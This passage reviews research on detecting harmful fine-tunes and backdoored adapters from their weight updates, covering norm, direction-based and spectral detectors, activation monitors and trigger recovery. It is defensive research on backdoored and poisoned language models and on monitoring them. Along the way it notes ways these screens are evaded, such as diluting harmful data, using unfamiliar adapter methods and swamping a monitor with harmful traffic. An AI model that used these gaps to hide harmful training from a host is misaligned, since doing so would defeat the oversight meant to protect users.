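That growth can easily reverse the order of two jobs ranked by norm. Suppose harmful jobs have norms 20% larger than benign ones after the same number of steps, and the norm grows with the square root of the number of steps. A benign job would then reach the same norm as a harmful one by training for 44% more steps, since 1.2² = 1.44. Customers' jobs vary in length by much more than that, so the AUROC of the raw norm would probably be lower on a real service than in these experiments.

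Paul found the same problem in a pilot study on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The study trained four adapters to prefer harmful answers and two to prefer unhelpful ones, and the updates were the same size when the adapters had trained for the same number of steps. A classifier that used only size features, such as the Frobenius and spectral norms, had an AUROC of 0.275 at telling the two objectives apart. Using features of the update's shape, such as its stable rank, gave an AUROC of 1.00.

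The AUROC below 0.5 probably comes from the test method, so it is not a good reason for the host to reverse the rule and treat small updates as the harmful ones. Paul scored each adapter with a classifier fitted to the other five. When the adapter under test was one of the two unhelpful ones, the other five included four harmful adapters and one unhelpful one, so a classifier with uninformative features would tend to predict "harmful", which pushes the AUROC below 0.5. The useful finding is that update size varied with the amount of training, not its purpose.

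The pilot compared two kinds of undesirable training, so it cannot show whether harmful jobs move a model further than benign ones. An earlier trial by Paul comes closer to answering this, because it compared three healthy adapters, made by ordinary fine-tuning on preferred answers, with four trained for 50, 150, 300 and 600 steps to prefer harmful answers. The 600-step adapter differed most from the healthy ones in behaviour, but its norm and other summary statistics were within 4% of the healthy average. The norm rose with the number of steps, so the shorter harmful runs produced smaller updates. A screen for unusually large updates would have flagged none of the four harmful adapters. The healthy and harmful adapters came from different training methods, so the match at 600 steps may be a coincidence of the settings, but a host could see the same thing in practice.

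### Backdoored models and their matched controls

In the SilentCall study, Pallakonda and colleagues found that backdoored models moved further than their matched controls. They measured this movement with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic of the matrix that changed most, so their ratios do not carry over to the update norm. For example, if two weights of 1 and −1 swap places, the Frobenius norm of the change is √8, but the statistic is zero because the matrix still contains the same values.

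Some of the gap came from longer training. The backdoored models trained for 398 steps and the controls for 200, because the controls' dataset was about half the size.

| Model | Ratio at the end of training | Ratio after about 200 steps each |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.20 | 1.95 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.46 | 1.25 |

The controls moved only about 5% further with each additional 100 steps, so training length does not explain the rest. The backdoored model also moved further in every matrix the researchers measured, with the largest shifts in early layers.

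Pallakonda and colleagues suggest treating a ratio above 1.3 as suspicious. The smaller model's ratio is well above 1.3 in both columns, but the larger model's is just below it at equal steps. In that case, they would rely on a second test, which compares both models' internal activity on ordinary prompts. A host could not use this test without running the model.

Each model size had only one control run, so the comparison can't show whether a ratio of 1.25 is outside the normal spread of benign runs under this recipe.

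The bigger obstacle is getting a control. The researchers had assembled the data themselves, so they could leave out the poisoned part and train on the rest. A host that receives a customer's dataset would have to find the harmful examples before removing them, and if it could find them, it would hardly need the audit. A host that receives a finished adapter has no data and must rely on the customer's description of how it was trained. Either host could train a control on another benign dataset, but the ratio would then include ordinary differences between tasks as well as any effect of a backdoor.

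Each control also takes about as much compute as the suspect job. The study's four supervised training runs took at most about eight hours in total on one high-end graphics processor, or around two hours each, so five controls for one suspect model would take around ten hours. A host could run these for a model it already had reason to doubt, or for a recipe that many customers share, but not for every upload.

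Other backdoors may not increase the distance. Bao and colleagues tested the update norm on models with a backdoor that produces toxic text, and the norm's AUROC was between 0.13 and 0.50 across six poisoning rates. Values below 0.5 mean that the backdoored models had often moved less than the clean ones. Each rate had only four test runs per model, so the exact values are uncertain, but nothing in them suggests that these backdoors made updates larger. The two studies used different data and distance measures, and they adapted different matrices. Bao and colleagues adapted only query and value matrices, whereas Pallakonda and colleagues found the largest shifts in the feed-forward matrices, which process each position in the text separately.

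### What size can tell a host

A host cannot reliably catch harmful jobs by flagging only unusually large updates or only unusually small ones. Harmful-compliance jobs tended to have larger norms than benign jobs in the controlled comparison, but the toxic-text backdoors often had smaller ones. Flagging both extremes would still miss jobs like Paul's most harmful adapter in the earlier trial, whose norm was close to the healthy average. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) criticises earlier safety research for measuring the size of parameter changes without their direction, because this makes it hard to isolate the part of the change that weakens safeguards.

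The norm of the parameter change is more informative when the host knows the training recipe. A host that trains on customers' datasets can compare each job with matched controls, and results from Bao and colleagues suggest that it could then use the norm to identify many jobs whose data is mostly harmful. But a filter on the training examples should also catch these datasets most easily. When customers upload weights instead, the host has no examples to filter and usually cannot verify the recipe, so a large norm is hard to interpret.

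The norm may also help to judge how serious a job is after some other test has identified its type. Among the adapters that Paul trained to prefer harmful answers, for between 50 and 2,000 steps, the norm had a rank correlation of about 0.99 with the rate of harmful compliance. The number of steps did nearly as well, so the norm was probably reflecting how long each adapter had trained. That could be useful for an uploaded adapter, since the host has no reliable record of its training length. But the host has to establish the type first, because among the adapters that had learned to prefer unhelpful answers, harmful compliance showed no clear relationship with training length, and a large norm would have been little evidence of danger.

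## Does the direction of the change say more than its size?

The direction of an update is better than its size at identifying what kind of job produced it. In the four comparisons where the norm had AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.74, a direction-based score from Bao and colleagues reached 0.91 to 1.00. But the host can interpret a direction only by comparing it with updates from jobs whose purpose it knows, and the result depends heavily on which jobs those are.

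### Scoring an update against known jobs

Bao and colleagues call their score TRACE. A host sets it up separately for each base model by training a reference set of three kinds of fine-tune: harmful compliance, refusal and ordinary benign tasks. It then scores a new job in four steps:

1. The host averages the updates of the harmful references, entry by entry, to get μC.
2. It averages the refusal references and the benign references separately and takes the midpoint of the two averages, μN. The midpoint gives both kinds equal weight, even if the host has more references of one kind.
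3. It finds the amounts γC and γN, neither of them below zero, that bring γC μC + γN μN as close as possible to the new update.
4. It calculates the score s = γC / (γC + γN).

Suppose an update had only two entries, with μC = (3, 1) and μN = (1, 3). A new job with the update (6, 10) is one μC plus three μN, so it scores 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25. A job with the update (10, 6) is three μC plus one μN, so it scores 0.75. Both updates have a norm of about 11.7, so we could not tell them apart by norm. Doubling an update doubles both amounts and leaves the score unchanged.

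On Qwen3-14B, jobs with no harmful examples scored 0.10 on average and entirely harmful jobs scored 0.85. On Qwen3-32B, the averages were 0.15 and 0.92. A score of 0.25 therefore does not mean that a quarter of the training data was harmful, and a host would need a separate threshold for each base model.

Real updates have hundreds of millions of entries, and no mix of two averages reproduces a new update exactly. The part left over does not affect the score, so TRACE measures which of two known groups a job resembles more, even when it resembles neither closely. If the updates in the example had a third entry that was zero in both averages, a job with the update (6, 10, 50) would still score 0.25, although most of its change lies in a direction that the references do not cover.

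### How the score responds to harmful data

Bao and colleagues trained four chat models on 19 mixtures of harmful and benign examples, from 0% to 100% harmful, with ten runs per mixture on each model. Ranking the runs by TRACE gave almost the same order as ranking them by harmful share, with rank correlations of 0.986 to 0.992.

The AUROC also depends on the share:

| Harmful share of the data | AUROC of TRACE against benign jobs | AUROC of TRACE against matched refusal jobs |
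|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.718 | 0.843 |
| 2% | 0.843 | 0.955 |
| 5% | 0.995 | 0.998 |
| 10% or more | 1.000 | 1.000 |

At a 5% share, TRACE separated harmful from benign jobs almost perfectly, while the norm's AUROC was about 0.61. At 1%, the norm was no better than guessing. TRACE did better, but it would still score a benign job above a harmful one in 28% of random pairs.

This breakdown probably explains why the overall AUROC was lowest, at 0.91, for harmful and benign jobs built from the same datasets as the references. It was 1.00 when the harmful data came from a different public dataset, or when the researchers had newly assembled all the data. TRACE is unlikely to work better on unfamiliar data. The tests on new data started at a harmful share of 5%, so they left out the low shares where the score makes most of its mistakes.

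The score depends more on the share of harmful examples than on their number. In runs of 100 steps with 50, 100 or 200 examples, dataset size hardly affected the score when the share stayed the same. When the number of harmful examples stayed the same, a larger share always gave a higher score. An attacker with a fixed number of harmful examples can therefore lower the score by adding benign ones, as with the norm, but must dilute the data much more than with the norm to avoid detection.

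Most of these runs were small, but the pattern held for larger and more varied datasets. Bao and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen on 10,000 examples from 13 public sources, including maths, code, science and translation, and replaced up to 10% of them with harmful examples. They kept the original references, which came from runs with 64 examples each. The score's rank correlation with harmful share was 0.979 on Llama and 0.992 on Qwen. At a share of 1%, the harmful runs scored 0.257 higher than matched refusal runs on Llama but only 0.064 higher on Qwen, which would leave little room for error in setting a threshold on Qwen. Each condition had only three runs per model.

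Training length affects these scores less than it affects the norm. Between 10 and 200 steps, the scores of benign and refusal jobs stayed flat or fell in six of eight combinations of model and job type. They rose modestly in the other two, refusal jobs on Mistral and benign jobs on Qwen.

### Harmful answers or harmful topics?

A high score might only mean that the training data was about weapons or drugs. If so, the screen would flag a customer who was teaching a model to refuse requests about those topics.

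To test this, Bao and colleagues scored their matched compliance and refusal jobs, which differ only in the answers to the harmful prompts. As the share of harmful prompts rose, the compliance jobs' scores rose too, while the refusal jobs' scores stayed much lower and generally fell. The scores separated the two kinds of job with an AUROC of 0.99. Both kinds covered the same topic, so the difference must come from the answers.

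The control is convincing on that point, but it makes the separation look easier than it would be in practice. All the refusal jobs used the same eight stock refusals as the refusal references, which make up half of μN, so the refusal jobs in the test closely resembled jobs the host already had. The test with a different public harmful dataset, which gave an AUROC of 1.00, also compared harmful jobs with refusal jobs and included no purely benign ones. A job that trains a model to discuss drug use frankly with patients would be harder to distinguish from a harmful one, and these tests included no jobs like that.

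### What a host would have to prepare

The full reference set has 16 fine-tunes of each kind, or 48 per base model, but fewer may be enough. With one of each kind, the rank correlation between score and harmful share was 0.92 to 0.96. But the scores typically varied by 0.05 to 0.12 depending on which references the researchers drew, compared with 0.01 to 0.03 with eight of each kind. This matters to a host with a fixed threshold, because a job that scores 0.4 with one set of references might score 0.5 with another.

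Bao and colleagues considered a reference set sufficient if its scores were close to those from the full set and it reached an AUROC of at least 0.97 for telling jobs with 10% harmful data from jobs with none. Llama and Mistral needed four references of each kind, and Qwen and OLMo needed eight. That is 12 or 24 fine-tunes per base model, each small enough to train on one GPU.

The references should use the same kind of training as the jobs being checked. For Llama, Mistral and Qwen, the direction that separated harmful jobs from others in LoRA fine-tunes was nearly at right angles to the one in full fine-tunes, with cosines between 0.003 and 0.006. For OLMo, the cosine was 0.951. Yet references from one kind of training ranked jobs from the other well on all four models, with rank correlations of at least 0.916.

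A cosine of 0.006 is tiny, but it may be enough to rank jobs because it is roughly 150 times larger than chance would give. The query and value matrices that the researchers compared have about 671 million entries in Llama 3.1 8B, and two random directions in a space that large would typically have a cosine of about 0.00004. Even so, a threshold set on one type of fine-tune may not suit the other.

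A host would also need references that cover every matrix a customer can adapt. The standard version of TRACE covers only the query and value matrices, so if an adapter changes only the feed-forward matrices, γC and γN are both zero. Bao and colleagues add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, and the score then comes out as 0, the safest possible value. The host would not need every layer, however. Using a quarter of the layers, evenly spaced, kept the rank correlation with harmful share at 0.968 or higher.

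### Does a higher score mean a more dangerous model?

A host cares about training data mainly because it affects how the model behaves after training. Bao and colleagues attacked 300 models from harmful, refusal and benign training runs with four automated methods for getting past safeguards, and used a separate classifier to judge whether the answers were harmful. The rank correlation between TRACE and the attacks' success rate was 0.93 for Llama, 0.89 for Qwen, 0.85 for OLMo and 0.72 for Mistral.

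Much of this correlation comes from differences between the three kinds of training. Harmful jobs have higher scores and weaker safeguards than refusal jobs, which is enough to produce a strong correlation even if the score doesn't track differences among the harmful jobs. Controlling for the kind of training and its length reduced the correlation to 0.52 for Llama, about 0.3 for Qwen and OLMo, and −0.18 for Mistral. TRACE is therefore better evidence of what someone trained a model to do than of how dangerous the model has become.

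The score also depends on the host having the right kind of reference. On the toxic-text backdoors that Bao and colleagues also used to test the norm, TRACE had an AUROC of 0.23, so it usually scored a backdoored model as safer than a clean one. When 25% or 50% of the examples were poisoned, every backdoored test model scored below every clean one. The backdoored models gave ordinary answers to ordinary prompts, so their updates may have resembled the benign references more than the harmful-compliance ones.

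The researchers then added a third average, made from 24 backdoored models, and counted similarity to it as evidence of harm. The AUROC for detecting backdoors rose to 0.72 overall, ranging from 0.56 for OLMo to 0.99 for Qwen. Eight reference models were not enough, giving an AUROC of about 0.35. The test also favored the method because the reference models had the same trigger and kind of poisoned data as the test models, and a host would rarely have two dozen examples of the backdoor it is looking for. Adding the third average lowered the AUROC for ordinary harmful compliance from 0.91 to 0.87 on familiar data and from 1.00 to 0.95 on the newly assembled data.

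### No separate region for harmful changes

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked in five Llama and Qwen models for a few directions along which harmful fine-tuning always changes a model and benign fine-tuning does not, but did not find any. If such directions existed, a host could measure how much of an update lay along them and would hardly need a reference set.

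The researchers fine-tuned each model on maths problems and, separately, on harmful answers. They took the main output directions of each update, which are the left singular vectors with the largest singular values, and measured how far these directions overlapped between updates, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). They made the same comparison with the change that had turned the pretrained model into a safe assistant. The largest overlap was between the harmful update and the maths update. If safety had its own region, the largest overlap should have been between the harmful update and the original safety training, since one undoes the other.

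They also trained models on a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful data, then deleted the part of the update that lay along the main directions of the original safety training. The models became less harmful but also got worse at maths, so the deletion seemed to remove learning in general rather than only harmful learning.

These results seem to conflict with TRACE, but overlap, unlike TRACE, does not depend on signs. An update X and its opposite −X have the same output directions, so their overlap is 1, although their cosine is −1. Training a model to comply and training it to refuse may well push the same weights in opposite ways, which would give a high overlap and clearly different TRACE scores. One baseline that Bao and colleagues tried fits this explanation. It compared the main input directions of updates without regard to sign or strength, and its AUROC was between 0.57 and 0.66 in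 the settings where TRACE reached 0.91 to 1.00. That baseline also dropped the output directions, so the missing signs may not be the only reason for its lower AUROC.

A host therefore has to learn from examples how harmful parameter changes differ from benign ones, since it can't look up a fixed "harmful direction" for a model. The choice of benign examples matters as much as the choice of harmful ones.

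### When the training method changes

Paul's main experiment shows how a poor choice of examples can mislead. It used 38 adapters for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model:

| Adapters | Number | How Paul made them |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 10 | Ordinary fine-tuning on preferred answers |
| Harmful | 8 | Preference training that favoured harmful answers |
| Unhelpful | 6 | Preference training that favoured unhelpful answers |
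| Weakened refusals | 6 | A chosen change written directly into the weights |
| Flattery | 4 | A chosen change written directly into the weights |
| From an earlier trial | 4 | Preference training |

A logistic regression on Paul's measures of size, shape and direction separated the healthy adapters from the rest, which Paul calls drifted, with an AUROC of 1.00. It also had the same AUROC for each of the six pairs among the first four groups in the table.

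The result for healthy and drifted adapters is hard to interpret because every healthy adapter came from ordinary fine-tuning and none of the drifted ones did. A classifier that had only learned to recognise ordinary fine-tuning would also have had a perfect AUROC, but it would flag an honest customer who used preference training to make a model more polite. Ruling this out would have required healthy adapters made by preference training, for example on the same pairs of answers without swapping which one the model should prefer.

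The models' behaviour gives some reason to suspect that the classifier was detecting the training method. The classifier gave healthy adapters drift probabilities of around 0.001 and preference-trained adapters around 0.999, whether they favoured harmful or unhelpful answers. But the unhelpful adapters complied with only 15% of harmful requests on average, close to the 11% for healthy adapters, while the harmful adapters complied with 27%. The rank correlation of 0.72 between drift probability and harmful compliance mostly reflects the gap between the healthy and preference-trained groups.

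The comparison between harmful and unhelpful adapters is cleaner, because Paul made both with the same method and settings. The AUROC was again 1.00, but the test set had only five adapters. If three were of one kind and two of the other, a random ranking would separate them perfectly one time in ten.

Better evidence comes from principal component analysis, which finds the main ways a set of updates differs without using labels. The first component separated the harmful and unhelpful adapters perfectly and was almost uncorrelated with the number of training steps. The second component correlated with the number of steps but did not separate the two groups. The direction of the updates therefore depended more on what the adapters had learned than on how long they had trained. However, all the adapters used the same random seed, and each objective had 200 training examples. The adapters in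 each group were probably almost the same run at different lengths, so the first component may partly reflect which examples they saw rather than what those examples taught.

As described earlier, Paul's classifier for preference-trained adapters rated all the directly written ones as healthier than benign adapters, which gave an AUROC of 0.00. Preference training spreads its change over many singular directions, whereas the direct method puts nearly all of it into one, and the classifier had learned to recognise only the first pattern. A score far below 0.5 is worse for a host than one near it, because the screen would rate these adapters as healthy.

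But the directly written adapters produced repetitive nonsense at every strength Paul tried. A small safety classifier labelled over 99% of their answers unsafe, while GPT-4o found none of 300 harmful. The experiment shows that a classifier can fail badly on a method it has not seen, but not that a working attack would get past it. Bao and colleagues tested TRACE only on supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, so its performance on other methods is also unknown. A host that accepts uploaded adapters cannot be sure which method the customer used.

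### Reading what an adapter adds

Another approach is to identify an adapter's subject without comparing the adapter with harmful jobs. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, published in July 2026 by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, does this for image models. For each adapted matrix, it takes the leading left singular vector, which is the output pattern of the strongest part of the update. It joins these vectors into one long list, a fingerprint of the adapter, and gives it to a simple classifier.

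The reason for using the left vector comes from an idealised adapter that has learned one subject. Its update to a matrix is

ΔW = γ w aᵀ, so that ΔW x = γ (a · x) w

where x is the input, a is the cue that makes the adapter respond, w is what it adds to the output, and γ is the strength. The leading left singular vector of this update is w, scaled to length 1, and the leading right singular vector is a, scaled in the same way. In the earlier worked example, X = [[0, 6], [0, 8]] responds to the second number in the input and adds something along the line (3, 4). Its left vector is (0.6, 0.8), and its right vector is (0, 1). Doubling X changes neither.

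Someone who shares an adapter can choose a different trigger word, which changes a, but the adapter still has to add the same subject to the image, so w should stay roughly the same. LoRA training also favours w. At the start, B is zero and A contains random numbers. If the training examples call for the change w aᵀ, the first step produces an update proportional to

w (AᵀA a)ᵀ

The random matrix AᵀA distorts the cue but leaves w intact. Two adapters trained on the same subject from different random starting points should therefore have left vectors that are more similar than their right vectors.

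The researchers tested this on 957 adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model, in seven categories: human faces of different ages, animal and plant genera, birds, scenes, objects, textures and land cover. They randomly varied the rank, learning rate and optimiser. For each category, they calculated an AUROC for telling its adapters from all the others, then averaged the seven values.

| What the classifier saw from each matrix | Average AUROC |
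|---|---|
| Three leading left singular vectors | 0.985 |
| Leading left singular vector | 0.979 |
| Eight largest singular values | 0.959 |
| Frobenius norm | 0.850 |
| Leading right singular vector | 0.822 |

The left vector clearly beat the norm, and the poor result for the right vector supports the explanation above. However, the singular values contain no information about direction and still reached an AUROC of 0.959. Much of the improvement over the norm therefore came from how the change was spread, not only from which way it pointed. The left vector reached 0.979, which cut the remaining gap to a perfect score by about half. That score makes the classifier look better than its accuracy at naming the right category out of seven, which was about three-quarters when each category counted equally.

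Unlike the norm, the fingerprint carried almost no information about the training recipe. Classifiers did no better than guessing when predicting the rank, learning rate or optimiser from it. It did carry some information about where the training images came from. A detector trained on birds from one image collection had an AUROC of 0.77 or 0.85 on birds from another, depending on which collection was used for training, compared with 0.957 when it was trained on both. A host should expect a similar drop when customers' images differ from the images used to make its references.

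Age is the most relevant category for child safety. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish adapters trained on adult, youth and child faces, all from one dataset of synthetic faces, and it had an AUROC of 0.993. For adapters trained on mixtures of adult and child faces, the classifier's probability of "child" rose with the share of child faces and passed 50% when about 55% of the faces were children's. When the training tied a person's age to a trigger word and included ordinary images to disguise this, the AUROC fell to 0.83, although it was still 0.96 for the child class.

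Most adapters on a real service would have nothing to do with age, so a useful detector must not confidently assign them to an age group. The researchers ran theirs on 627 adapters of birds, scenes, objects, textures and land cover. It never gave any of the three age groups a probability above 0.7, their threshold for a confident error. The highest of the three probabilities averaged 0.367, barely above the 0.333 that equal probabilities would give. The detector also made no confident errors on 100 adapters of people whose age was not part of the labels. These tests show that it rarely reacts to irrelevant content, but adapters of adults who look young would be a harder test.

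The fingerprint also remained detectable when the researchers altered adapters after training. The AUROC for age started at 0.992 and did not change when they multiplied the update by 4 or by 0.25, or stored the weights in 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. With 4-bit numbers it fell to 0.990, and with random noise as large as the weights it fell to 0.985. Rescaling has no effect because multiplying a matrix by a positive number leaves its singular vectors unchanged. The researchers found two further methods of deliberately fooling the detector that worked moderately well, but withheld the details so as not to help offenders.

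The researchers used only lawful training data, with apparent age as the nearest legal substitute for abuse material. They never trained or tested an adapter on abuse material or any other sexual content involving minors. Their results show that whether an adapter depicts children can be detected from its weights, but many innocent adapters also depict children. Whether the method could recognise abuse material itself remains unknown. The researchers suggest using the detector's confidence to decide which adapters to review first.

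### Watching the same directions while the model runs

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) instead uses singular vectors to monitor the model's internal activity as it processes prompts. Its method, WeightWatch, is designed to detect when the changes from fine-tuning are unusually active.

For each layer, WeightWatch takes the 20 leading left singular vectors of the update to each of two matrices, the attention output matrix and the last matrix of the feed-forward block. Both matrices write directly into the model's internal state, so these vectors are directions in that state. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 of them. As the model processes ordinary prompts, the monitor calculates the cosine between the internal state at each token (a word or part of a word) and each direction, and records the highest and lowest values for each direction. If a new prompt produces a value outside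 the range for any direction, the monitor flags the prompt and widens the range to include the new value.

The false positive rate falls as the monitor processes more traffic. After 999 ordinary prompts, the next one is equally likely to hold any place in the ranking of all 1,000 along a given direction, so it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of setting a new maximum and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions and n prompts, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. For 1,280 directions, this limit drops to 1% after 256,000 prompts. The actual rate can be much lower, since one unusual prompt may set several new maximums or minimums at once.

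Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on models with backdoors that make them comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. In eight of nine set-ups, it flagged between 93% and 100% of conversations with the trigger the first time they appeared. In the ninth, whose triggers included "2024" and "OpenAI", it flagged only 67%, probably because those words are common in ordinary conversations and had already widened the recorded range. It did much better with different trigger words. In all nine set-ups, it flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary conversations.

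These figures are not comparable with those for TRACE, because WeightWatch scores inputs rather than fine-tuned models. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), a study of backdoor detection, leaves WeightWatch out of its comparison for the same reason. A host could not use WeightWatch to refuse an adapter at upload, but could use it to catch a backdoor when someone triggers it, without knowing the trigger in advance.

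Using the same vectors to judge a model has had mixed results. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) translated weight changes into lists of words, partly from their leading left singular vectors, and gave the lists to a language model. It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored full fine-tunes but none of 48 backdoored LoRA adapters.

The monitor depends on harmful requests being rare. If a customer fine-tunes a model for harmful compliance and then sends it mostly harmful requests, those requests would soon become part of the recorded range. A host could avoid this by setting the range with its own prompts, but an honest customer with specialised traffic might then trigger many alerts. The monitor also works only if fine-tuning changes the two matrices it follows, so it would have no directions to watch in adapters that change only the query and value matrices,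 like those trained by Paul and by Bao and colleagues.

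## Can a screen on weights find a hidden backdoor?

Screens on weights can find nearly every backdoor of the kinds they were trained on, but they often fail on other attacks, base models and adapter methods.

Backdoors are still one of the best reasons for a host to examine weights, because the weights contain the backdoored behaviour whether or not a prompt includes the trigger. Ordinary tests reveal a backdoor only if they happen to include its trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives the example of a model that names capital cities correctly but agrees with any wrong answer the user suggests if the prompt starts with a certain two-word phrase. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token phrases, far too many to try.

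### Twenty numbers from one layer

The detector from Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues uses 20 numbers, five statistics from each of four attention matrices in layer 21. It is based on the idea that a backdoor is a very simple task, with one trigger and one response. Learning it should concentrate the weight update in one component, giving a large leading singular value and low entropy. A benign task, such as solving maths problems, should spread the update more evenly.

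The researchers tested the detector on three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. After calibration, it correctly classified all 50 new benign and all 50 new backdoored adapters for each model. But a detector that wrongly flags nearly 6% of benign adapters could still produce no false alarms on a model's 50 benign adapters about one time in 20.

An earlier version of the paper, *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, added the four updates together before measuring them, which left five numbers per adapter. On Llama 3.2 3B, that detector misclassified one of 50 benign adapters and two of 50 backdoored ones. Adding updates can lose information because opposite changes in two matrices cancel out.

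It is unclear whether the benign and backdoored adapters were trained the same way. They all had rank 16 and targeted layer 21, but Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues do not give the learning rate, the number of steps or the ordinary data in the backdoored adapters' training sets. The benign adapters were trained on data from eight public datasets covering general instructions, maths, code and other tasks. If the backdoored adapters were trained on a narrower mix or for longer, the classifier could have separated the groups by that difference instead of by the backdoor.

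Another concern is that each adapter seems to have changed only one layer, since the researchers' comparison of layers distinguishes "the finetuned layer" from the rest. Customers usually adapt many layers, and a backdoor spread across them might leave a weaker trace in layer 21.

A separate analysis of 2,104 adapters found that the base model influenced an adapter's standardised spectral statistics more than the presence of a backdoor did, so a host has to recalibrate the detector for each base model. The average cosine similarity between two adapters' statistics was 0.32 when they shared a base model and −0.15 when they did not.

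### Clean and backdoored adapters with the same recipe

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* provides a better-controlled comparison because its clean and backdoored adapters learned the same task with the same training recipe. The task was to recognise prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker slips into a model's input. The backdoor made the adapter label an injection as harmless when the trigger was present.

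On a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the variation in size-corrected update norm across an adapter's matrices separated all 30 backdoored adapters from all four clean ones. Clean adapters ranged from 1.024 to 1.052 × 10⁻⁴ and backdoored ones from 1.062 to 1.119 × 10⁻⁴. The gap was only about 1%, so a small change in the training recipe could close it. A threshold set at rank 16 caught no backdoored adapters at rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter at rank 32.

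The statistic also failed on the larger, 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, where its AUROC fell to 0.65 and no related statistic exceeded 0.70. On a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, its AUROC was 0.56. The average norm separated the Llama adapters perfectly, but there were only six of them and the study had 19 candidate statistics, so at least one could easily have done so by chance.

These results only partly support the idea behind the 20-number detector. On the smaller Qwen model, entropy was lower in the backdoored adapters, as expected, with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.92. But direct measures of how much the largest singular values dominated had AUROCs of only 0.52 to 0.64. The type of backdoor may explain the difference. Some of the adapters that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained had to produce an unusual word, "HACKED", whereas the adapters in these results only had to choose the wrong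 one of two labels they already used.

### PEFTGuard and Z-PEFT

Two detectors have been tested on PADBench, a much larger collection of 13,300 adapters that Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) assembled in *PEFTGuard*. For each task, they drew the clean and backdoored training sets from the same source, so a classifier could not separate clean from backdoored adapters just by recognising the task.

PEFTGuard, their detector, multiplies out the updates to the query and value matrices in every layer and feeds all the entries to a convolutional neural network, a type of network often used for images. For Llama-2-7B, the input has more than a billion numbers. The researchers trained the network on 80% of the adapters in each group and tested it on the rest. Its accuracy was 98% to 100% across the datasets, adapter methods and base models in their main tests. A base model with matrices of a different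 size needs a new classifier.

*Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026) reduces each of the same Llama adapters to 49,152 numbers. For every attention head (one of the units that work in parallel within an attention layer) in every layer, it calculates 16 statistics of the singular values for each of three matrices: the query update, the value update and their sum. It then applies logistic regression to these numbers. On new adapters from settings included in its training set, it had an AUROC of 0.999.

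Both groups of researchers also left something out of the training set and tested the detector on it:

| What the training set lacked | AUROC of PEFTGuard | AUROC of Z-PEFT |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.98–1.00 | 0.999 |
| Adapters of the tested rank | 0.995–1.00 | 0.96–1.00 |
| A close variant of LoRA | 1.00 | 0.99–1.00 |
| AdaLoRA | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| One of four attacks on a news-sorting task | 0.92–0.99 | 0.91–0.99 |
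| The Alpaca attack, which produces toxic text | Not tested | 0.64 |

The PEFTGuard figures come from tests by Sun and colleagues. When Pitzalis and colleagues limited PEFTGuard's training to 24 hours, its AUROCs on the held-out news attacks were between 0.80 and 0.88.

The four news attacks use different triggers: a rare word, a fixed sentence, a grammatical structure and a biblical writing style. Training PEFTGuard on several of these attacks helped it recognise one it hadn't been trained on. When Sun and colleagues trained it on only one, its accuracy on the others was usually between 50% and 65%. When they modified the training method and used three attacks, its accuracy on the fourth was 90% to 95%.

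A detector could rank backdoored adapters above clean ones fairly well and still have low accuracy because its threshold was in the wrong place. After training on biblical-style triggers, PEFTGuard had an AUROC of 0.85 on grammatical triggers but an accuracy of exactly 50%, which is what a classifier would get by giving every adapter the same label if half of them were backdoored. A host facing an unfamiliar attack would have no labelled examples for correcting the threshold. Pitzalis and colleagues avoid this problem in their accuracy figures by setting the threshold from the known number of backdoored test adapters, which a host would not know.

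Z-PEFT had an AUROC of 1.00 on the Alpaca attack when its training set included that attack, and 0.64 when it did not. The remaining training data still contained another attack that produces toxic text, from a closely related dataset. The weights therefore contained enough information to identify the Alpaca backdoors, but the classifier could not use it without examples of the attack.

The detectors failed worse on AdaLoRA, which adjusts the rank of each matrix's update during training. Both usually scored backdoored AdaLoRA adapters as safer than clean ones unless their training sets included AdaLoRA, in which case both worked well. A host would do better to refuse to score adapters made with an unfamiliar method than to treat a low score as evidence that they are safe.

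Neither detector was tested on a completely new dataset together with an attack left out of its training data. When Pitzalis and colleagues left out an attack on the news task, they still trained their detector on other adapters for that task. An uploaded adapter may combine an unfamiliar task with an unfamiliar attack, so these results could overstate how well the detectors would work in practice.

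Pitzalis and colleagues also retested the earlier five-number detector by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues. Its average AUROC on left-out news attacks was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. Its AUROCs were only 0.41, 0.45 and 0.64 on three attacks that were in its training set, so unfamiliar attacks can't be the whole explanation. PADBench contains updates to only two of the four matrices the detector was designed for, and the detector's designers had chosen layer 21 for a different model. The retest shows that five statistics from one layer are not enough in general, but it did not cover the 20-number version, so it does not contradict that version's perfect results.

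### Translating the weight change into words

These classifiers produce a score or label that doesn't show what the backdoor does, and they need backdoored examples for training. Khilar instead looks for the trigger, using only a few clean fine-tunes for comparison. The method measures how strongly the changes in early layers act on each token in the vocabulary, then ranks the tokens by how unusual that effect is. For 14 ordinary backdoors in two models with fewer than 400 million parameters, the top-ranked token was always part of the trigger.

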